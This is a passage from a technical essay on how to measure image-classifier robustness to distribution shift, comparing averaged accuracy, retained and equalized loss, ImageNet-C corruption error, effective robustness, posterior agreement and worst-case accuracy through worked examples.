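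- Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one available in each scenario and looks at the largest shortfall. FreeMatch's is 0.181, at level 1, and ICT's is 0.142, at level 0, so ICT wins narrowly.
- A threshold rule counts the scenarios where the result is good enough. If the team needs an accuracy of 0.60, ICT qualifies at all six levels and FreeMatch at five. If it needs 0.65, FreeMatch qualifies at three and ICT at none.

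McPhail and colleagues recommend choosing among such rules based on how bad a failure would be and how much risk the decision-maker accepts. What equal weights favour depends on how the evaluator numbered the levels, so they are not a neutral option even for someone with no information.

### Relabelling the levels

Suppose an evaluator relabels each level t as t², so the six levels become 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1. The order of the levels, both endpoints, and the models, images and accuracies stay the same. Under the trapezoid rule, FreeMatch's area falls from 0.640 to 0.598 while ICT's stays at 0.620, so ICT now ranks above FreeMatch.

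The new labels place the mild levels closer together and the severe ones farther apart. The stretch from the first point to the third, where FreeMatch is well ahead, shrinks from 40% of the axis to 16%. The last step, where FreeMatch collapses, grows from 20% to 36%. ICT's curve is nearly flat, so the new spacing makes almost no difference to its average.

A uniform distribution over the new labels corresponds to the density P(t) = 2t over the old ones, so the average old label is two thirds instead of one half. Relabelling therefore implicitly changes the assumed deployment.

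Expected accuracy avoids this problem if P moves along with the levels. With six separate probabilities this is obvious, because the weighted sum uses the probabilities and accuracies but not the labels. If the condition now labelled 0.04 had a probability of 0.30 when its label was 0.2, it still does. For a continuous P, the density has to change with the scale. If s = t² is the new label, the new density is

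Q(s) = P(√s) / (2√s)

The extra factor exactly offsets the squeezing and stretching, so ∫Q(s)Acc(√s)ds equals ∫P(t)Acc(t)dt. In practice, small differences can remain if the evaluator redraws the straight lines on the new axis. The protection also depends on tying P to real conditions, such as 5,000 stray images, because defining P as "uniform over the levels" just gives the area again.

A more realistic example than squaring the levels is to define the level in He and colleagues' data as the share of the unlabelled pool that comes from unseen classes. If the pool held 5,000 seen-class images, as their results suggest, dividing each share by the largest gives levels of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.96 and 1. FreeMatch's area on this scale is 0.705, although the curve over the first 60% of the axis is now just a straight line between two measurements.

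The trapezoid rule amounts to a set of weights on the six accuracies, so the table can show each average in the same form.

| Average | Weights from t = 0 to t = 1 | FreeMatch | MTCF | ICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1/6 each | 0.634 | 0.730 | 0.620 |
| Area, original levels | 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.640 | 0.729 | 0.620 |
| Area, levels squared | 0.02, 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32, 0.18 | 0.598 | 0.720 | 0.620 |
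| Area, share of pool | 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.705 | 0.746 | 0.619 |
| Expected, mostly mild | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.710 | 0.749 | 0.619 |
| Expected, mostly severe | 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.552 | 0.711 | 0.620 |

The choice of levels has reversed rankings in published work too. Shen and colleagues compared average accuracy on ImageNet-C with the area under the curve on their own scale of visible damage. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images in the milder half of that scale. One network trained on images with altered textures was more accurate on ImageNet-C than another such network, but had a smaller area over the full range.

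### What an average hides

Two curves with similar averages can be very different. Compared with training on labels alone, FreeMatch gains 0.143 at level 0 and loses 0.177 at level 1. Neither difference can be recovered from the areas (0.640 for FreeMatch and 0.617 for labels alone), which suggest that FreeMatch's use of unlabelled data is mildly helpful.

A collapse at one level lowers the area under the curve only slightly. FreeMatch drops by 0.165, from 0.605 at level 0.8 to 0.440 at level 1. Without that drop, its area would have been only 0.0165 higher, because the last point has a weight of one tenth. A gain of 0.083 at any one inner level would have offset the drop. For a user who cannot tolerate failure at the worst level, the lowest point of the curve is more informative than its average.

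An average also hides where two curves cross. Shen and colleagues tested two sizes of the same image network on uniformly distributed noise. The larger network was more accurate until the visible damage reached about 0.8, then its accuracy fell rapidly to well below that of the smaller one. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports crossings when the level is how far an attacker may alter each image. At the smallest of three strengths, a network trained on attacked images had an error rate of 0.38, against 0.43 for one trained with a loss function designed for robustness. At four times that strength, the first network's error rate was 0.68 and the second's was 0.57. The paper also reviews 22 conference papers on such attacks from 2019 and 2020, 12 of which gave results at only one strength.

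Some curves peak in the middle. Zlotnikov and colleagues placed objects on backgrounds that ranged from very unusual for the object to very typical, and the detectors did best between these extremes. A flat curve or a steadily falling one could have the same area under it, yet each shape would call for a different remedy.

### When one curve wins under every P

One curve has a higher expected accuracy than another under every P exactly when it is higher at every level, a relation mathematicians call dominance. If the gap between the curves is positive everywhere, any weighted average of the gap is positive too. If the second curve ties or leads at any level, the first has no advantage under a P that puts all its weight on that level.

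MTCF dominates the other two example methods. Its lead over ICT is between 0.071 and 0.154 at the six levels, so its lead in expected accuracy is also in that range, whatever P is. The range for its lead over FreeMatch is 0.012 to 0.252. Relabelling the levels cannot reverse either result, because a curve that is higher at every level is still higher after the levels move. The evaluator can therefore choose MTCF over the other two without knowing P, but needs P to predict how accurate it will be.

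McPhail and colleagues state that if one option beats another in every scenario, every robustness measure ranks the two the same way. This is true of fixed-weight averages and the worst case, but not of measures that reward steadiness, which favour ICT over MTCF.

A classifier that is better at every tested level may still be worse at levels in between. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate sets of attack strengths, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every strength in the first set and the other is better at every strength in the second. Real curves seldom behave this way, but a narrow lead at widely spaced levels is weak evidence about the levels in between.

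When two accuracy curves cross, partial knowledge of P may still be enough to tell which method has the higher expected accuracy. Suppose a team knows only that a more severe level is never likelier than a milder one. Any such P over the six levels is a mixture of uniform distributions over the first level, the first two, and so on up to all six. The team therefore only needs to compare the two methods' mean accuracies over each of these sets of levels. FreeMatch's mean is higher than ICT's in all six comparisons, by 0.142 over the first level alone and by 0.014 over all six. Despite the crossing and the collapse, FreeMatch has the higher expected accuracy under any such P.

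## Separating robustness from clean accuracy

High accuracy on clean data raises a method's average over levels. FreeMatch has a larger area under its curve than ICT only because it starts so far ahead that its later fall does not erase the lead. Measuring robustness separately from accuracy requires correcting for this starting point. Researchers have done so by dividing by clean accuracy, comparing with one reference model, or comparing with a population of models, but these corrections often give conflicting results.

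### Retained accuracy

The simplest correction divides the area by clean accuracy:

retained accuracy = area / Acc(0)

Dividing a method's average accuracy over the levels by its clean accuracy gives the share of clean accuracy it keeps. This share is 0.842 for FreeMatch (0.640/0.760), 0.945 for MTCF and 1.003 for ICT. The division reverses the order of ICT and FreeMatch, and it puts ICT ahead of MTCF even though MTCF is more accurate at every level.

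Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the same ratio for adversarial perturbations, where the level is the strength ε of an attack:

R = ∫ f(ε) dε / [f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)]

Here f(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of strength ε, and the integral runs from the weakest strength, ε₀, to the strongest, ε₁. When ε runs from 0 to 1, R is the retained accuracy. R was needed to compare classifiers of handwritten digits, which got about 99% of clean images right, with classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, which peaked at around 80%. The comparison used 20 networks of each of three designs on each dataset, attacked at strengths from 0 to 0.3. The photograph classifiers were less robust even after dividing by starting accuracy, so their lower starting accuracy did not explain the difference.

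Kunhardt and colleagues require R to be at most 1, because something that raises accuracy hardly counts as an attack. ICT's R of 1.003 exceeds that limit. R can exceed 1 here because stray images are not an attack, but ICT's gain is too small to mean much.

A worse problem with the ratio is that a method can raise its score by losing clean accuracy. Suppose FreeMatch's clean accuracy were 0.650 instead of 0.760, with its other five accuracies unchanged. Its area would fall from 0.640 to 0.629, but its retained accuracy would rise from 0.842 to 0.968. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" scores even higher. With five equally common classes, its accuracy is 0.2 at every level, so its retained accuracy is 1.

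### Relative and equalized loss

With A0 for clean accuracy and Ax for accuracy at noise level x, the two label-noise measures that Sáez and colleagues compare are

relative loss of accuracy = (A0 − Ax) / A0

equalized loss of accuracy = (1 − Ax) / A0

Lower values are better for both measures, and the second is meant to correct the first. Retained accuracy is one minus the relative loss averaged over the levels, so it has the same weaknesses.

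At level 1, the relative loss is −0.005 for ICT, 0.104 for MTCF and 0.421 for FreeMatch. The equalized loss is 0.399 for MTCF, 0.613 for ICT and 0.737 for FreeMatch, which moves MTCF to first place. The reason is clear once the second formula is split up:

equalized loss = relative loss + (1 − A0) / A0

The added term is the ratio of wrong to right answers on clean data. It is 0.295 for MTCF, 0.316 for FreeMatch and 0.618 for ICT. The term penalizes ICT heavily for misclassifying 38% of clean images, but FreeMatch still ranks last because its accuracy falls so much.

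The idea came from a measure that compared a classifier's error under noise with the lowest error theoretically possible. That lowest error is usually unknown because it depends on the true distribution of the data, so Sáez and colleagues used a perfect classifier as the reference instead. The 1 in the formula comes from this substitution.

Relative loss has drawn two main criticisms. It is zero for random guessing at every noise level, and it favors weak classifiers whose accuracy happens to improve. An accuracy increase from 0.30 to 0.34 gives a relative loss of −0.13, while an increase from 0.80 to 0.84 gives −0.05, so the much worse classifier appears more robust.

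To test their correction, they mislabelled 10% of the training examples in 32 datasets and trained two classifiers, C4.5 and a support vector machine. C4.5 is a decision tree that prunes its branches to avoid fitting noise. The support vector machine's decision boundary depends on a few examples near it, so a single wrong label can move it. The two measures ranked the classifiers differently on 13 of the 32 datasets. On one of these, vowel, the tree's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.9% and the support vector machine's from 99.3% to 87.1%. The tree has the lower relative loss, although it is 12 percentage points less accurate on the noisy data.

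Equalized loss gets that case right, but so does the much simpler rule of comparing noisy accuracies and ignoring clean accuracy. On all 32 datasets in their results, the classifier with the lower equalized loss also has the higher accuracy at 10% noise.

When the two rules disagree, equalized loss can be the worse guide. If one classifier falls from 0.95 to 0.60 and another from 0.70 to 0.68, their equalized losses are 0.421 and 0.457, so the first ranks as better even though it lost far more accuracy and ended up less accurate. The measure combines performance with robustness, as Sáez and colleagues intended, so it should not be read as a measure of robustness alone.

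### Allowing for chance

Dividing by clean accuracy treats all of that accuracy as something the classifier could lose, but a classifier that has learned nothing still scores at chance. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) gives a two-class example in which one classifier falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and another from 0.95 to 0.792. Both lose about 16.7% of their clean accuracy, but the first now performs at chance while the second is still useful.

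Their remedy is to subtract chance accuracy, π, from the denominator:

g(t) = [Acc(t) − Acc(0)] / [Acc(0) − π]

The first classifier's value is −1, a total loss, and the second's is −0.352. The area under g, computed by the trapezoid rule, summarizes the whole curve. Grisi and colleagues use this area for models that diagnose tissue images, where the level is how strongly diagnosis and hospital are associated in the training data. At level 0 the two are independent. At level 1 the diagnosis can be inferred from the hospital, so a model can learn to recognize the hospital's staining or scanner instead of the disease.

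Adding 1 to that area gives the share of above-chance accuracy that a method retains. The table shows this share for the example methods, with chance at 0.2, and for the classifier that always answers "cat".

| Measure | FreeMatch | MTCF | ICT | Labels alone | Always "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.640 | 0.729 | 0.620 | 0.617 | 0.200 |
| Retained accuracy | 0.842 | 0.945 | 1.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
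| Retained above chance | 0.786 | 0.926 | 1.005 | 1.000 | undefined |
| Relative loss at level 1 | 0.421 | 0.104 | −0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Equalized loss at level 1 | 0.737 | 0.399 | 0.613 | 0.621 | 4.000 |

The correction does not change the order of the three methods, since all three are tested on the same five classes and start well above chance. It matters more when the number of classes differs. A two-class classifier that starts at 0.95 accuracy and drops to chance at the slightest shift still retains about 53% of it, while a ten-class classifier that does the same retains about 11%. Kunhardt and colleagues warned about this and restricted their comparison to ten-class datasets.

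However, the formula is unstable when clean accuracy is near chance. If clean accuracy is 0.25 and chance is 0.2, a change of 0.01 could easily be an accident of training, yet it counts as a fifth of the classifier's accuracy above chance. For the "cat" classifier, the formula divides zero by zero.

### Dividing by a reference model

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are not equally hard, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

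corruption error = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the severities. The mean corruption error is the average over all corruptions, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

Clean accuracy is still in there, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes everywhere gets a lower score. The relative form takes it out by subtracting each network's clean error first:

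relative corruption error = Σ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images, averaged over the severities, and ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, misclassifies about 71%. ResNet-50's corruption error is the ratio of these rates, 71/88.6, or 80%. On clean images, AlexNet's error rate is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%, so noise adds about 45 points to AlexNet's error and about 47 to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's relative corruption error, the ratio of these increases, is therefore 104%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%.

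The same thing happens across the benchmark:

| Network | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error | Relative form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mean corruption error falls by almost a quarter, but relative mean corruption error rises slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded in 2019 that the newer networks handled corrupted images better mostly because they handled all images better, and that robustness had barely changed. The last two networks in the table improved on both measures. One of them, DenseNet-121, beats ResNet-50 on corrupted images despite being worse on clean ones.

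The conclusion about ResNet, however, depends on measuring robustness by subtraction. Multiplying the published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives each model's average error rate, and therefore its accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 0.565 on clean images to about 0.21 on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's falls from 0.761 to about 0.39. The drops are 0.35 and 0.37, so ResNet-50 looks no more robust. But ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by a ratio of accuracies, since it keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps 37%. A ratio of errors makes it clearly less robust, because corruption multiplies its errors by about 2.6 and AlexNet's by 1.8. All three calculations use the same four numbers, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them measures robustness "in itself".

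Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do as the divisor, even one that is always wrong, which would make the score a plain average of error rates. Any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice also determines how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for changes in brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels), so dividing by it makes one point of improvement on brightness worth 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. A classifier that is 6 points better than its rival on brightness, 8 points worse on impulse noise and equal on the rest has a worse plain average error but a better mean corruption error.

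The relative form weights corruptions more unevenly because it divides by AlexNet's added error, which is 13 points for brightness but 49 for impulse noise. A small divisor can let one corruption dominate the score. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scores 117.9 in the relative form, and nearly half of the excess over 100 comes from JPEG compression, where it scores 229.

A published mean corruption error also depends on which AlexNet error rates were used as the divisor. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, names the earlier paper that supplied its AlexNet numbers, and reports the plain average error alongside the mean corruption error. The plain average doesn't depend on AlexNet, so it is safer for comparing results across papers, provided that the images are the same.

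### Trend lines across many models

If ratios and differences disagree about how much a model ought to lose, it is possible to look at what other models of the same clean accuracy do lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took this approach with 204 ImageNet models. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the standard one, and fitted a line through the 78 models that had no special training for robustness. A model's effective robustness is its height above the line:

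effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

The function β gives the accuracy under shift that the line predicts. It was fitted after each accuracy p was converted to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and keeps the predictions between those limits.

Taori and colleagues' motivating example has two models. The first drops from 0.80 accuracy on the standard test to 0.75 on the shifted one, and the second drops from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is slightly more accurate under shift, but it lost 0.14 while the first lost only 0.05, so they want to call the first more robust. The first model has the higher effective robustness as long as β rises by more than 0.01 between standard accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90. For example, if β were 0.68 and 0.80 at those two points, the first model would score +0.07 and the second −0.04.

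The line fitted some shifts very well. For ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original, standard accuracy explained practically all the variation in shifted accuracy. Most techniques meant to make models robust left them on or near the line. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but this did not help consistently. One network trained on 300 million extra images was 1.1 points above the line, and another trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below it.

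Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial corruptions poorly predicted robustness to real-world shift. Among models outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them did not help much. A good summary score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of robustness on unaltered photographs.

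A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both the standard and shifted tests, because lower standard accuracy also lowers the shifted accuracy predicted for it. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy with a robustness technique minus its shifted accuracy without it. For example, on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

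The method needs many models, so it cannot score three methods by themselves. It also needs a line.

### When the line fails

On some test sets, accuracy does not rise linearly with ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. They fitted a separate line to each group because a single line would fit both poorly.

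The meaning of "effective robustness" has also drifted. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term for the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy, which is retained accuracy at one level of shift, and checks its results against the distance from a trend line. The two measures rank models with equal standard accuracy in the same order but can rank others differently. In the paper's experiments, the ratio rose with the maturity of the saved model, with a correlation of 0.978. But the later models' shifted accuracy grew more slowly than the trend line predicts from their gains in standard accuracy, so the trend-line measure rates them less favorably than the ratio does. The paper also repeats the trend-line calculation with three different sets of models defining the line, a sensible precaution for anyone who reports this measure.

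A more serious objection is that a close linear fit between standard and shifted accuracy may itself be misleading. Researchers often took such a fit as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps on the original data and hurts elsewhere, such as a link between a hospital's scanner and the diagnosis. If models relied heavily on such patterns, the most accurate ones on the original data should do badly under shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the fit can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of shifted examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test set for subsets where the fit does not hold, and it found coherent ones in widely used benchmarks.

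An invented example shows how this can happen. Three models have accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 at the first hospital. At the second, three quarters of the patients belong to group A and the rest to group B.

| Accuracy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Second hospital, group A (75%) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Second hospital, group B (25%) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
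| Second hospital, everyone | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.720 |

The pooled accuracies rise in a perfectly straight line, and model 3 looks like the best choice for the second hospital, but it is the worst for three quarters of the patients. Real cases can be this bad. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an account of the research from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, reports that some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

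With enough models and test images, a search for such subsets will find some on which the order reverses by chance. A subset is therefore convincing only if its members have something recognizable in common or the reversal also appears in new data. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that their subsets are semantically coherent, which partly addresses this concern.

Other evidence also points to spurious correlations as the cause. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data, and these methods failed on datasets whose groups came from strong spurious correlations. Splitting the data into groups was apparently not enough to cause the failure, because the methods still worked when PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, was split by the object shown. Rank correlations there, averaged over five methods, ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across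 objects.

Pooling can also hide failures in measures other than accuracy. Grisi and colleagues score each tissue sample by whether a model places it closer to samples with the same biology from another hospital or to samples with different biology from the same hospital. Two of the models, Virchow2 and CONCH, had the same median score, but the hospital mattered at least as much as biology for 12.9% of samples with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH.

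Where group labels exist, it helps to compute the trend line for known groups as well as for the whole test set, because a model can be above the pooled line but below the line for the people it will serve.

### Can accuracy measure robustness at all?

All of these corrections start from accuracy. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that this is the wrong place to start. They propose two properties that a measure of robustness should have:

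- It should not increase as the shift gets stronger.
- It should distinguish models only by how they respond to the shift, and not by how good they are at the task.

Accuracy generally has the first property but not the second. Their example compares a perfect classifier with one that gives the same answer for every input. They count both as fully robust because neither changes its behaviour when the inputs shift, but their accuracies are very different.

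This example doesn't count against retained accuracy, since both classifiers retain all of theirs. A stronger counterexample would be a two-class classifier that gets 80 of 100 clean images right and 80 of the 100 shifted versions right, but gets no image wrong in both versions. Its accuracy is unchanged, so every measure in this section that uses only the classifier's own accuracies shows no loss, even though its answer changed on 40 images.

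Carvalho and colleagues detect such changes with a measure they name posterior agreement. It feeds the same trained classifier an image and its shifted version and converts the classifier's scores for each into probabilities over the K classes. For each image, it multiplies the two probabilities of every class and adds up the products, which gives the chance that two random draws, one from each set of probabilities, name the same class. With pᵢ(j) and qᵢ(j) for the probabilities of class j before and after the shift, and N images, the measure is

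agreement = log K + (1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ pᵢ(j) qᵢ(j)

The evaluator calculates agreement without using the true labels. A single setting, β, makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter, and the evaluator uses the value that gives the highest agreement. If the answers never change, sharp probabilities are best and agreement reaches its maximum, log K. If the answers often change, sharp probabilities greatly reduce agreement, so the best β is low and agreement is close to 0.

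With two classes and a classifier that is equally confident about every image, agreement depends only on the share of answers that change. It is 0.693 if none change, 0.368 if 10% change, and 0.020 if 40% change, as in the example with the 20 mistakes. Agreement therefore detects a failure that accuracy misses.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had already counted changed answers in 2019, using short sequences of slightly altered images. They found that ResNet-50 changed its answer only 58% as often as AlexNet, averaged over the types of alteration, although the relative corruption errors of the same two networks had shown no progress. Posterior agreement adds the classifier's confidence to the count.

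An obvious objection is that a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust but useless. It gets the highest possible agreement, so an evaluator who chose by agreement alone could select it. Sáez and colleagues had used a very similar example to argue that a measure is faulty if it gives a perfect score to a classifier that has learned nothing. Carvalho and colleagues take the opposite view, that the constant classifier should get a perfect score because robustness is separate from skill. The two groups agree about how classifiers behave but disagree about whether calling one "robust" should imply that it is good.

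An evaluator can build usefulness into the score. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) measures the area between a classifier's curve and that of a naive classifier, so a constant classifier scores zero. When accuracy falls steadily from A to the naive level N at attack strength S, this area is about half of S × (A − N). One network had a clean accuracy of 0.684 on a problem where N is 0.1, and it lost its predictive power at a strength of about 0.07. The approximation gives an area of 0.0204, and the full calculation gives 0.0197. On the example curves, subtracting the naive level of 0.2 leaves 0.529 for MTCF, 0.440 for FreeMatch and 0.420 for ICT. These scores rank the methods in the same order as the plain areas, so subtracting the naive level rules out useless classifiers but doesn't separate robustness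 from clean accuracy.

The experiments by Carvalho and colleagues support using agreement alongside accuracy more than replacing accuracy with agreement, and the researchers describe the two kinds of measure as complementary. On images of digits with up to five altered features, such as colour and position, accuracy kept falling as they altered more features, while agreement levelled off or rose slightly. They read this as evidence that robustness and performance are different things, though a slight rise under a stronger shift fits poorly with their own first property. In another test, they used agreement instead of validation accuracy to decide which stage of training to keep. They judged the resulting models by accuracy on shifted data, which was usually higher, by as much as 16.6 percentage points, but in a few cases lower.

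Agreement also applies in fewer settings than accuracy, because it needs one trained classifier and two versions of each input. ImageNet-C meets these requirements, but the experiment behind the three example curves does not. An evaluator could compare the answers of a network trained at level 0 with those of one trained at level 1, but two networks trained at level 0 from different random initializations would also disagree on some images. The evaluator would have to measure that disagreement first to avoid attributing it to the stray images.

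## Worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy is the height of the robustness curve at its lowest point:

worst-case accuracy = min Acc(t), for t from 0 to 1

The minimum accuracy is always one of the measured values, because a straight line between two measured points never falls below the lower one. The minimum is 0.692 for MTCF, 0.618 for ICT and 0.440 for FreeMatch. MTCF and FreeMatch do worst at level 1 and ICT at level 0, but ICT's accuracies are so close together that the level of its minimum means little.

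FreeMatch has a larger area than both ICT and training on the labels alone, but its worst-case accuracy is far below both of theirs. At level 1, it is less accurate than training on the labels alone, which scores 0.617. In Guo and colleagues' view, a robust semi-supervised method should gain from unlabelled data and, in the worst case, do no worse than labels alone. Of the 15 methods that He and colleagues tested, 14 beat labels alone at level 0, but only eight do so at every level. One of the other seven falls short by only 0.001.

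### Which decisions depend on it

Worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on expected accuracy for any distribution P over the tested levels. The two are equal when P puts all its weight on the worst level. The bound is useful when nobody can estimate P.

Worst-case accuracy suits decisions where good outcomes cannot make up for one bad outcome. This applies to a team that trains a single model on an unchecked pool of data, and to a buyer who requires a minimum accuracy under every listed condition.

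Worst-case accuracy matters less for a classifier that will handle thousands of photographs in varying fog, where expected accuracy is the better guide. A team that chose ICT over FreeMatch for its higher worst-case accuracy would also lose 0.142 in accuracy if its pool turned out to be clean. Worst-case accuracy also matters less if the team can notice a bad result and switch. It could train one model with FreeMatch and one on the labels alone, then keep whichever does better on held-out labelled images. With only 100 labels, though, it has few to spare for this.

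The minimum ignores the rest of the curve. A method that scored 0.440 at every level would have the same worst-case accuracy as FreeMatch.

### The worst of which levels?

Relabelling the levels changes FreeMatch's area but leaves its worst-case accuracy at 0.440, because the minimum depends on which conditions the test includes, not on the numbers used to label them.

Adding a test level can lower the worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. If the test stops at level 0.5, FreeMatch's worst case is its score of 0.635 at that level, which is better than ICT's 0.618. Extending the test to 0.6 lowers FreeMatch's worst case to 0.608 and puts ICT ahead. Reports of worst-case accuracy should therefore state the range tested, and figures from studies with different ranges are not comparable. Adding levels within the range can also lower the minimum, partly by chance, because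 the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low.

The highest level at which accuracy still meets a requirement can be more practical to know than the worst-case accuracy. FreeMatch's accuracy falls below the labels-alone accuracy at a level of about 0.57, or roughly 14,000 stray images. A team that is sure its pool contains far fewer has little reason to worry about the collapse at level 1.

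Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to single images in *CNS-Bench*. They use an image generator to add more and more snow, for example, to a picture and record the failure point, the smallest amount of snow at which the classifier gets the picture wrong. A histogram of failure points over many pictures shows whether a classifier tends to fail in light snow or only when snow covers the object.

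He et al. use "worst-case" in another sense. Their worst-case adjacent discrepancy is the steepest fall between neighbouring levels, calculated as change in accuracy divided by change in level. It is −0.825 for FreeMatch, whose accuracy drops by 0.165 over the last 0.2 of the range, but only −0.385 for FixMatch, a related method with a fixed confidence threshold. Yet FixMatch's lowest accuracy is 0.365, well below FreeMatch's, so the two kinds of "worst case" rank these methods in opposite orders. Because the discrepancy is a slope, it also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

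### Two definitions of robustness

Jia and colleagues turn expected accuracy (EA) and worst-case accuracy (WA) into formal definitions of robustness:

- A method has σE-expected robustness if |Acc(0) − EA| ≤ σE.
- A method has σW-worst-case robustness if |Acc(0) − WA| ≤ σW.

Every method satisfies both definitions for some σ, because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. A claim of robustness in this sense is therefore empty until somebody names the σ. The informative number is the smallest σ that works, which is the gap itself, and lower is better. With every level equally likely, the gaps for the example methods are:

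| Method | Clean accuracy | Expected accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Smallest σE | Smallest σW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeMatch | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.440 | 0.120 | 0.320 |
| MTCF | 0.772 | 0.729 | 0.692 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| ICT | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The first definition is flawed because it uses an absolute value, which penalizes an average above clean accuracy as much as one the same distance below it.

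In one test, Jia and colleagues took 100 labelled film reviews from IMDB and mixed a growing share of Amazon reviews into the unlabelled data. Pseudo Label, which trains a network on its own most confident guesses, had a clean accuracy of 0.545 and an average accuracy of 0.634. SoftMatch, which weights such guesses by confidence, had 0.553 and 0.532. The absolute gaps between clean and average accuracy are 0.089 and 0.021, so SoftMatch counts as about four times as robust under the definition, although the Amazon reviews helped Pseudo Label and hurt SoftMatch. Without the absolute value, Pseudo Label's gap is −0.089, and it correctly ranks as the more robust method.

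The absolute value in the second definition has no effect, because the minimum includes level 0 and so cannot exceed clean accuracy. Pseudo Label's lowest accuracy on the reviews was its clean accuracy, so its σW is zero, the best possible value, even though the same curve looks fragile by the first definition.

However, σW shares the weakness of every measure that starts from clean accuracy. When the benchmark put grey images among the unlabelled photographs of CIFAR-100, MTCF had its lowest accuracy, 0.170, at level 0, so its σW is also zero. Training on the labelled images alone scored 0.368. Readers therefore need the worst-case accuracy as well as the gap.

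### Levels nobody tested

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, examined whether a method that does well at the highest tested level of shift also does fairly well slightly beyond it. They made ten noisy versions of MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, by adding random speckle. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the speckle rose in steps of 0.08 to a maximum of 0.8.

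They trained networks on the clean images and the mildest noise, using standard training and more than 20 algorithms meant to help networks cope with unfamiliar data. For the main comparison, they trained 20 models per algorithm with different settings and starting points, picked the three most accurate at degree 4, and measured their accuracy at degrees 5 and 6. The table gives some of the average accuracies in per cent. The small network has four layers, and CAD, Mixup and spectral decoupling are three of the algorithms meant for unfamiliar data.

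| Training | Network | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Small | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| CAD | Small | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
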